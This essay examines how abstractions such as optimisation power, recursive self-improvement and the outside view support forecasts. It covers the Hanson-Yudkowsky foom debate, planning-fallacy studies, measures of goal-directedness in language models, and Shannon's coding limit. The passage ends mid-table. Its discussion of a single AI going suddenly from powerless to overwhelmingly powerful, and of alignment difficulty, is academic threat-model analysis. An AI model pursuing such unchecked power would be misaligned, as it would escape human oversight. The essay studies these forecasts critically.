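# How general concepts can support specific forecasts of technological change, and how to judge them

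## What an abstraction is and how forecasts use one

Forecasts of technology usually start from a record of similar cases. An analyst who wants to know what batteries will cost in five years can plot their cost over the last twenty and extend the line. When no such record exists, forecasters reason from a general concept instead. They argue, for instance, that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve its own design would advance faster than any technology before it. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether concepts this general can support specific forecasts.

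Concepts of this kind are abstractions. An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest, so that people can reason about different things in the same way. For example, a physicist who keeps a body's mass, position and speed, and ignores features such as its colour, can use the same equations for a planet and a cannonball.

### The hammer and the boundary

In a November 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson used a hammer to explain abstraction. He wrote that to work out how much energy a hammer delivers, one needs only its length, the mass of its head and the percentage of energy that goes into recoil. The post appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

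School physics shows why so little information is enough. If the hammer turns about the hand at angular speed ω, a head of mass m at distance L moves at speed ωL and has kinetic energy ½m(ωL)². With a half-kilogram head, a 30-centimetre handle and a swing of 20 radians a second, the energy is 9 joules. If a fifth of that goes into recoil, the nail gets about 7 joules. The handle's colour doesn't affect the result, but ω does, and ω depends on the carpenter's arm. So an abstraction can fit a hammer perfectly and still give no prediction until somebody supplies a fact from outside the abstraction.

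Other features matter for other purposes. Volume and mass determine how hard the hammer is to carry in a tool kit, and texture and colour determine whether it would look good on a wall. Its length and electrical conductivity matter if someone is thinking of holding it up in a lightning storm. One item on Hanson's list is a small technology forecast. It predicts when powered hammers will displace ordinary ones by comparing the two tools' cost, their weight and the human energy they require, which can be done without a history of earlier hammer replacements.

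Hanson wrote the list because Yudkowsky had been contrasting "deep" reasoning about causes with "surface" analogies. Hanson thinks no feature is deep for every purpose. If a hammer and a mask share a texture and colour balance, for example, the analogy between them is deep for predicting how the hammer would look as wall art but only surface-level for predicting how hard it would be to carry.

Yudkowsky answered the next day with a different definition. He described an abstraction as a boundary around possible things, events or patterns, meaning "lump these things together for predictive purposes". He used the death of Socrates to distinguish two ways of drawing the boundary. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he resembles other humans who have died of it. Or one can reason that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junction between his nerves and muscles.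 A chemist could make the second prediction without ever having seen a poisoning, because it rests on experience with the parts, organic molecules, rather than with people who drank hemlock.

Yudkowsky also returned to the tool kit example. Volume and mass do not determine how awkward a thing is to carry, since a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be very awkward to carry. Yudkowsky argues that everyone sees this immediately because they imagine packing the pin, and that Hanson was already relying on a causal picture when he chose which features to consider.

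The two definitions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests, because choosing the features also chooses the group. If the chosen features are "long and conducts electricity", the hammer belongs with golf clubs and metal ladders, and a wooden mallet is excluded. The two men disagreed about which part of the process needs defending. Hanson asked whether an abstraction suits the purpose and whether people have vetted it by testing it on many well-known cases before relying on it in unknown ones, while Yudkowsky asked where the boundary came from. This mattered because Hanson grouped the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry together as sudden increases in the rate of growth, and expected machine intelligence to resemble them. Yudkowsky objected that using one word for all of these very nearly finished the argument.

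### The outside view and the inside view

Psychologists had studied a related choice since the 1970s. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel knows something about its author and plot, and something about how novels sell in general. Forecasting from the results of similar past cases later became known as the "outside view", and forecasting from a model of the causes at work in the present case became known as the "inside view".

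Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect the outside view even when they have the data for it. They called one result the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take despite long experience of running late. This happens partly because small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If there are ten such hazards, each independent and with a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A planner who considers each hazard separately will think it unlikely and promise a date that the project will probably miss.

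In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that its members privately guessed they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own guess, which was in the same range as the others. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view.

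Better evidence comes from experiments. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7% of the whole group finished by their own best estimate. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished even by then. For everyday tasks such as fixing a bicycle or writing a letter, the average prediction was 5.0 days and the average time taken was 9.2. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their remarks were about their plans for the task and 7% about their past experience.

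In the most useful of these studies for our subject, Buehler and colleagues tried to make the forecasts more accurate. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled their experience with similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then had to work out what date their usual habits implied and describe how events might lead to it.

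| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Linked the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 |

Remembering past assignments had almost no effect until the students connected those memories to the task in front of them. Making that connection removed the optimism, but the last column hardly changes because the third group's errors were as large as the others', with some predictions too early and some too late. The students remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, and Buehler and colleagues point out that a forecast on that basis would have been far too pessimistic. In a further study, observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience and guessed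 too late. So the outside view corrected a bias towards optimism, at least among Canadian undergraduates with homework, without making individual forecasts more precise. Kahneman and Tversky had promised little more than some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

In 2003, Britain made forecasts based on a class of similar projects compulsory for major public works, as Park notes in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*.

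The method requires someone to choose a class of similar cases. For a new book, the class might be the same author's earlier books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general, and each choice gives a different forecast. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way around this difficulty for new technologies. An analyst can't sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different fields, but can compare the percentage by which each ran over budget, because overruns reflect how realistically people plan. As with Hanson's hammer, the analyst drops almost everything about the projects and keeps one ratio, which creates a reference class where there was none. The outside view therefore needs an abstraction as much as the inside view does.

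For some questions, the forecaster has little or no distribution of past results and must rely on what is known about the case itself. Kahneman and Tversky gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* treats this difficulty as a matter of degree. Someone who has watched many people sleep can be fairly sure that the next person will sleep about eight hours, should be less sure about a cat, and has very little to go on if the next case is death. Another speaker in the dialogue objects that every manager of a late software project will now claim that the project is as different from past projects as a cat is from a person. The reply that such managers are fools is fair, but it gives no test for telling a real difference from an excuse. For cases that really are different, Yudkowsky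 proposes a "weak inside view", which means drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions from a causal model, and only where the support strongly favours one side.

### The exchanges of 2008 and 2021

The 2008 argument centred on two of Yudkowsky's own abstractions. An optimisation process is any process, such as natural selection or human design, that reaches outcomes which rank high in some preference order and would be unlikely to arise by chance. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce a working vehicle, yet engineers produce cars routinely. Yudkowsky measures the strength of such a process in bits, by how small a target it hits among all possible outcomes. Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Human science also builds on its own results, but human brains have changed little since people invented farming.

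Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated in blog posts, mostly in November and December 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. They debated in person in 2011. "Foom", in the title of the book, is their slang for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities. They agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The difference matters in practice because people who expect one AI to overtake everything else have to get its goals right before it starts.

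Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo held the second exchange on the chat service Discord in September 2021, with Nate Soares as moderator. Ngo is listed in the collected logs, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, as working at OpenAI. They began on 5 September by discussing how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an advanced AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thought it extremely hard. Ngo thought a broad range of difficulty was plausible and found the evidence of the previous decade mildly encouraging.

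On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to the concepts themselves. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was wrong in related ways about recursive self-improvement and "consequentialism". In MIRI's summary of the conversations, consequentialism means a process that searches "paths through time" and selects the ones that score highest. A closely related idea was expected utility theory, which holds that a consistent agent acts as if it weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. The stakes were higher than in 2008, because Yudkowsky believed that humanity would survive only through a development his model did not foresee, which he called a miracle. He put the chance of survival this way below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle.

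Both exchanges come down to three questions, and the hammer shows what a good answer to each looks like. The first is whether the concept picks out anything in real systems. A scale and a ruler are enough to measure a hammer's head mass and length, whereas it is far from obvious what an engineer should measure in an AI to find its optimisation power. The second is whether a forecast follows from the concept. The energy of a hammer blow follows once somebody supplies the speed of the swing, but a person can understand recursive self-improvement and still doubt that it implies a date or a rate of progress. The third is how anyone would know that the forecast was good. A carpenter can test a forecast again by hitting another nail, but Kahneman's team had only one textbook and one completion date, and a forecast about the first AI to redesign itself will also have only one outcome.

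## Optimisation power: its definition and the trouble of measuring it

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimisation power that would apply equally to a car designer, a chess program and natural selection. It requires a preference order, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to count them.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave the calculation in three steps. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, which gives the chance of doing this well by picking at random. Then take the logarithm of that chance to base 2 and change its sign. If k outcomes out of N are at least as good as the one reached,

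optimisation power = −log₂(k/N) bits.

A process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has k = 2 and N = 8, so it scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million outcomes. Scores for unrelated tasks add up. Hitting a quarter of the outcomes in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits) means hitting one thirty-second of the combined outcomes, which is 5 bits.

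A process can score highly without finding the best possible outcome. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of rearranging the atoms in a Toyota Corolla. A few other arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla isn't optimal despite its high score.

Yudkowsky wanted the concept to be useful for prediction. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky thought people should call something an optimiser only if doing so lets them predict more than a simpler description would. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it wants to land heads" predicts nothing beyond what "it always lands heads" does.

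He also distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he described as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By this standard, natural selection is powerful but stupid, because it needs millions of species and enormous amounts of time.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems, and he regarded the formula as an ideal that practical methods approximate. This is reasonable, and probability theory is often used the same way. But an approximation is useful only if different people would arrive at roughly the same number, and for optimisation power they often wouldn't.

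### How the inputs change the score

Suppose an engineer picks one of four designs that tie for best among 1,000. The target is 4 in 1,000 and the score is 7.97 bits. A colleague then notices that 900 of the poor designs differ only in trivial details and counts them as variants of one design. That leaves 101 designs, and the same choice now scores 4.66 bits. Other changes to the inputs move the score further:

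| How the outcomes are ranked and counted | Chance of doing as well | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 designs count separately | 4 in 1,000 | 7.97 |
| 900 poor designs count as one | 4 in 101 | 4.66 |
| The comparison is with a competent rival who picks one of the best four a quarter of the time | 1 in 4 | 2.00 |
| A customer's ranking puts only half of the designs below this one | 500 in 1,000 | 1.00 |

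The philosopher Stuart Armstrong gave a purer example of the counting problem in 2012, crediting the idea to Tim Tyler. An agent wants to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, 0 is one of 10¹⁰ possible outcomes, and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 bits for the same obvious answer, because there are more ways it could have done badly.

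The preference order raises a different difficulty. Hanson, commenting on *Optimization*, observed that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences, though he added that this caused surprisingly little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that we can infer the preferences from part of the evidence and use them to predict the rest. This works well for a chess program whose past games are available to study. An AI that nobody has built has no such record, so a forecaster must either assume its preferences or draw only conclusions that hold for nearly any preferences.

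The competent rival in the table changes the baseline, meaning the outcomes to expect if no optimiser were at work. Yudkowsky accepted that people shift this baseline without noticing. He thought they kept saying that AI had made no progress partly because they compared its results with what any person would find obvious, and not with random noise. He wanted the formula to use the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", which Armstrong pointed out is a strange instruction. To score a system, one has to imagine the world without it but otherwise the same, then match each outcome there to one in the world that contains the system. Random legal moves will do as the baseline for a chess program, but it's much less clear what the world economy would look like if only its engineers were removed.

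Even with an agreed baseline, a surprising result is weaker evidence of an optimiser than it appears. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the outcome is with an optimiser than without one, and the formula includes only the probability without one.

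### What the score leaves out

Since the formula uses only a ranking, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better. He saw no reason to fear it. A reader replied that little improvement is possible in that direction, and that the measure is right to keep the difficulty of finding a solution separate from the size of the improvement. The reply is fair if the aim is to describe a search, but people who forecast the effects of AI would also need the size of the improvement, because they want to know how much will change.

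The score is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Another of Armstrong's readers compared subtraction with the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. If each has one right answer among 2³⁰⁰ candidates, solving either scores 300 bits. Subtracting 300-bit numbers is trivial for a computer, but no known method solves all such logical formulas efficiently. A program that could do so would be a much greater achievement than a calculator, but it would get the same score.

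Luck can also inflate the measurement. If a lottery ticket has a one in 16 million chance of winning, its owner scores about 24 bits when it wins. One can avoid this by scoring the action on its average over all possible outcomes. Buying the ticket then scores about 1.5 millionths of a bit.

Wealth is harder to exclude from the measure. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Armstrong accepted that, by this measure, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't consider that a defect, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is. Yudkowsky answered by defining intelligence more narrowly, as efficient optimisation across many domains.

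Dividing by resources would lower the king's score, but only if somebody can add up gold, soldiers and years in one unit. Ignoring resources doesn't work either, because the program with the highest score would then usually be one that tries every possibility in turn. Armstrong replied that a real machine running such a program would run out of time and achieve nothing. This answers the objection, but only by making the score specific to one program on one computer with one deadline, so a forecaster who moves the program to a faster computer has to measure again.

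### Attempts at repair

Armstrong considered scoring a system by what it could achieve while people tried to stop it. This measure is closer to what worries people about advanced AI, but a very powerful system with nearly impossible goals would score close to zero. He suggested that the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition might work better, but did not develop the idea.

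*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) takes a more systematic approach. It aims to make optimisation measurable, as Claude Shannon did for information by giving it a standard unit. Instead of counting outcomes, it uses a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was a quarter. This solves the problem of how to count outcomes, because trivial variants of a design divide its probability among themselves instead of adding to the total. The remaining difficulty is choosing the default, and a commenter on the post argued that finding the right one is "the entire problem".

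Another flaw is that, when scores are averaged over possible results, an agent could raise its optimisation power by choosing a worse action. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. An action that guarantees the middle outcome is worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth only 2 on average, but its average score is 0.79 bits.

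The obvious remedy is to use the outcomes' values as well as their ranking. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, then calculating what share of the total value expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. For the three outcomes above, the best one accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, which is what the original formula gives. An impossible event can therefore almost cancel the effect of using values. The two researchers rejected this version because it was too sensitive to the worst outcome.

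Three months later they proved a result that explains why the search was going badly. They set six requirements for a measure of optimisation power. It should change smoothly, and it should stay the same if someone multiplies all the values by a positive number or adds a constant to them, because neither changes what an agent would choose. It should be zero when an action leaves expected value unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected value. The score of an uncertain action should be the average of the scores of its possible results. They showed that any measure meeting all six is just expected value on a particular scale, so optimisation power would not be a separate quantity to measure.

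Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested avoiding the problem by dropping the averaging requirement. His measure is the smallest shift in the default probabilities, measured by a standard statistical distance, that would produce a result at least as good in expectation. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 80% scores 0.32 bits. Making it certain gives an infinite score, which is hard to use.

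Alex Altair, who also researches optimisation, defended the plain ranking in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He argued that agents need numerical values to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of one thing or a 60% chance of another, but that natural selection makes no such choices. If he is right, the original formula describes optimisation well enough, and the trouble arises when it is also used to describe agents, which were the subject of the forecasts at issue in 2008.

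### Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems

More recent work has the more modest aim of measuring how closely a system's behaviour fits a goal that the researchers choose. This has been done mostly in small artificial worlds, where the task defines the goal and the possible outcomes.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott returned to the problem with Fox and other new colleagues. They start with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They imagine a family of model mice that all seek the cheese but differ in how reliably they get it, and that otherwise behave as randomly as possible. They pick the model that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with those of a coin. The average natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50, against −0.69 for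 the coin, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

This measure uses values, and doubling them all doesn't change it. It also gives a sensible result when a goal becomes easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the measured goal-directedness towards it fell, because more routes led to success and reaching the goal was weaker evidence of trying.

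Researchers still have to choose which variables to count, however. Any agent that behaves in a completely fixed way has maximum goal-directedness towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal very little. If researchers leave out the variable the agent's goal concerns, its score may be misleadingly low. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted a measure that was easier to compute, so in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* they looked at whether an agent's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple goals. They too tested their definition in toy environments.

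For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated what a system can do from how fully it does it. They score a model by

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Choosing at random gives about 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build 18 cm towers but its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested the parts of the task separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulated 10,000 towers built with the measured accuracy.

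Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each. The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, but the models could repeat them without limit. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not, and its towers were not the best available. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed below its full ability.

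The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is the best evidence so far that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model and not an effect of one task, but it comes from a single block-stacking environment and from models that developers have since replaced. Goal-directedness also differs from optimisation power. Everitt and colleagues deliberately divide out ability, so a weak model that uses its full ability can score 1, which is higher than a very capable model can score if it takes shortcuts.

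Behaviour alone can also mislead because a system may pursue a goal with a mistaken picture of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to find its way to a goal square in 300 random grids, ten times each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a "decoded map" of where the model seemed to place the walls, the goal and itself. The map was right for around 70% of squares. The researchers could then check whether a wrong move on the real grid would have been a good move on the decoded one.

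| Wall density | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (open) | 100.0% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction. The table weakens this conclusion a little, because the share is lowest in the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, by about 87% to 82.5%. And when the researchers altered the model's internal activity at one layer to try to change its moves, it had little effect.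 The decoded map may therefore be a by-product of whatever guides the model.

Arghal and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on the choice of preference order. They put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would have put these detours down to incompetence.

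Researchers can now measure something close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, provided that they build the test environment and define success themselves. But the scores don't transfer between settings. Nobody can add a block-stacking result to a maze result, or use either to say how many bits of optimisation power a future AI would have in the world economy.

### The test against history

Yudkowsky also used optimisation to explain why change was faster in some past periods than in others. Natural selection and human thought kept producing new things, and occasionally one of these improved the process that had produced it. His main example was sex, which let natural selection recombine genes and so changed how selection works. He called such changes "meta-level", and wrote in June 2008 that after each one "everything proceeds faster from there".

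Hanson turned this into a prediction within days. If Yudkowsky was right, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should have come with the start of natural selection and the start of human culture. Smaller jumps should have come with cells, sex, writing and science, and everything else should have mattered less. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
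- thread-like bacteria, 3.5 billion
- single cells with a nucleus, 1.8 billion
- sexual reproduction among such cells, 1.1 billion
- animals with many cells, 0.6 billion

By his count, perhaps two of the five belonged to Yudkowsky's middle rank and none to the top one. The arrival of human culture was far less noticeable.

Hanson thought the economic record gave a clearer test. The growth rate had risen by a similar factor at each of his three transitions (humans, farming and industry), whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that the first rise was by far the largest. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused the rise of farming or that science had caused the rise of industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve harvests. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an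 industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy first.

Yudkowsky wrote in November that he was surprised, because it hadn't occurred to him to derive predictions of this kind, and farming hadn't come to mind when he thought of major innovations. His main answer was that population and output don't track optimisation. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, natural selection will replace the old wolves with these better hunters, and there will be fewer wolves in total. Better weapons can have the same effect on people. In a very competitive industry, a machine that cuts costs by 30% may leave its owners no richer, because customers get the whole benefit.

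He wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, and split that speed into three parts. The slope describes how easy it is to find improvements close to the current design, and how large those improvements are. Resources are what the process searches with, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. Efficiency is how much searching the process does with those resources, which depends on how it works.

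With these terms Yudkowsky could describe events that didn't fit Hanson's ranking. Farming supported about a hundred times as many people, slightly worse fed, so it increased the resources available for thinking. Cells mostly improved the slope, because they made it worthwhile for chemicals to specialise. An ordinary invention could have a huge effect if it opened up enough new possibilities, and meta-level changes were so rare that they would explain only a small part of the record. Hanson agreed with much of this. He accepted that meta-level innovations might be larger on average, but said other features, such as how many new possibilities an innovation opens up, also help predict its effect.

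Because the scheme has three adjustable parts and no measurement of any of them, it can fit almost any history. Yudkowsky partly saw this problem. When he reached DNA, he couldn't settle whether it belonged with the meta-level changes, and joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". If growth sped up after an invention, someone using the scheme can say that the slope, the resources or the efficiency improved, and if it didn't, they can say that growth was the wrong thing to look at.

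Yudkowsky's reply may not save the concept, but it does show that Hanson's test of it was poor. Hanson used one source's list of dramatic fossil events, which doesn't give growth rates, and he himself said that the record was too patchy to expect a strong match. The wolf example is a good reason not to infer the speed of natural selection from the number of animals. Hanson's evidence on farming and industry is stronger, but it counts against a simple ranking of innovations that Yudkowsky said he had never held.

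But the reply also removes support that his forecast needed. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to gain power over the physical world, and he described such power as the end of a long chain that begins with knowledge. If that chain is too tangled to test his account on farming, it's hard to see why it should be straightforward for AI. Hanson had asked in June why anyone should worry about a future meta-level change if past ones didn't line up with the times when growth sped up. Yudkowsky answered that the past had almost no examples of a process redesigning itself throughout, so the historical record showed only what happens without recursion. That is true, but it means history can't support the forecast either.

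Yudkowsky said he tried to use the theory to make predictions about AI only when the question looked easy, like whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, over half a billion years ago. When Hanson said he hoped there was some other data to connect the abstractions to, Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how much Hanson wanted to rely on them. Predicting the next doubling time of the economy would need a close fit to data, he said, but predicting whether AI progress would be smooth would not. However, the second question is easy only if improvements don't become harder to find faster than the AI becomes better at finding them. That depends on the slope and the efficiency, which nobody had measured.

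Yudkowsky did name some measurable alternatives to growth. One was the time a new trait takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Another was the amount of biological complexity that a species can maintain, although he knew this was hard to judge. The "lowly" liver fluke has a far more complicated life than a frog, with a swimming stage and time spent in a snail, on a blade of grass and in a sheep. He also guessed that natural selection speeds up with the logarithm of population size, until the population is large enough for every nearby mutation to occur. On that guess, a population of a million would evolve only twice as fast as a population of a thousand. He noted that biologists could test this in a laboratory, but he had not done the mathematics and cited no experiment.

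## How a general principle yields a specific forecast

Nobody can yet measure an AI's optimisation power in the world at large, but engineers have made accurate forecasts from equally general principles. A principle can set a limit on performance, show what a design needs to work at all, give the direction of a change, or rule out an outcome. Limits and requirements tend to give the most exact forecasts because they contain measurable quantities.

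### Limits

Anyone who sends data by radio has to cope with noise. Engineers protect the data with a code, which adds extra symbols so that the receiver can correct errors. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the theory of how well any such code can do. On a Gaussian channel, where the noise is random and follows a bell curve, reliable transmission requires a data rate R that satisfies

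R < W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

The formula also fixes the least energy a transmitter can spend on each bit. Signal power is the energy per bit, E, multiplied by the rate R. Noise power is the noise density, N₀, multiplied by the bandwidth W. If η stands for R/W, then S/N = η(E/N₀), and substituting this into Shannon's formula gives

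E/N₀ > (2^η − 1)/η.

A rate-1/2 code sends two symbols for every bit of data, so η is 1 and the minimum ratio is also 1. Engineers write this as 0 decibels (dB), on a scale where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is about a factor of two. Even with unlimited bandwidth, no code can work below −1.59 dB.

Engineers took about half a century to get close to the limit. Costello and Forney (2006), who both worked on the problem, recount this history in *Channel Coding*. A transmitter that uses no code needs 9.6 dB to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000. NASA's standard code of the 1970s came within about 2.5 dB of the limit for its rate, so it used about 78% more energy than the minimum. In 1993 Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of how reliable each bit is. At rate 1/2, their method came within about 0.7 dB of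 the limit, or about 17% above the minimum energy. Later codes of a different family came within 0.04 dB, or about 1%, in simulations.

Nobody could have derived these dates from Shannon's theorem. Shannon proved that a long code chosen at random will very probably work, but a decoder that compares the received signal with every possible 1,000-bit message has to make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ comparisons. By 1962, Robert Gallager had invented the family of codes that later came within 0.04 dB of the limit, but the electronics of the time couldn't run them, and researchers then ignored them for thirty years. A forecaster in 1962 could therefore have calculated the eventual performance almost exactly and been wrong by decades about when it would arrive.

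The theorem was useful for judging claims, though. Many researchers assumed that the inventors of turbo codes had made a 3 dB mistake, and laboratories needed about a year to confirm the result. If the inventors had claimed a result 1 dB better, researchers could have rejected it without a laboratory test, because it would have been below the theorem's limit.

A limit applies to a case only while the case meets certain conditions, called scope conditions. Telephone modems show how easily a forecaster can miss a change in these conditions. The V.34 standard of 1994, which Costello and Forney call the "ultimate modem standard", eventually carried 33.6 kilobits a second using up to 3,429 symbols a second. If we take the bandwidth to be 3,429 hertz, Shannon's formula requires a signal about 890 times as strong as the noise for that speed. Carrying 56 kilobits a second over the same bandwidth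 would require a ratio of about 82,000. Yet V.90, a 1998 standard, provided for modems at that speed without breaking Shannon's limit. Telephone companies had made their networks digital, and the new modems sent data directly over the digital part, so the old calculation described a channel they no longer used.

Shannon's limit works as a forecast because it is a theorem about quantities that engineers can measure, and there is no such theorem for optimisation power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View* and the posts around it, accepted that physics limits what anyone can do with finite hardware, but expected these limits to be so far above the abilities of human brains that they would not affect his forecast. This is plausible, but a limit that far away can't be used to predict how quickly AI will advance or where it will slow down before reaching the limit.

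### Requirements

The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the conditions a rocket has to meet. A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards. If it expels a small mass dm at exhaust speed u, conservation of momentum means that its own speed rises by u dm/m, where m is its remaining mass. Adding up these small gains from the full mass m₀ to the empty mass m₁ gives

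gain in speed = u ln(m₀/m₁).

Reaching low Earth orbit takes a total gain of about 9.4 km/s, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. The equation then gives the share of the take-off mass that has to be propellant in a rocket with one stage:

| Exhaust speed (km/s) | Full mass divided by empty mass | Propellant | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 5.2 | 80.8% | 19.2% |
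| 4.4 | 8.5 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 3.7 | 12.7 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
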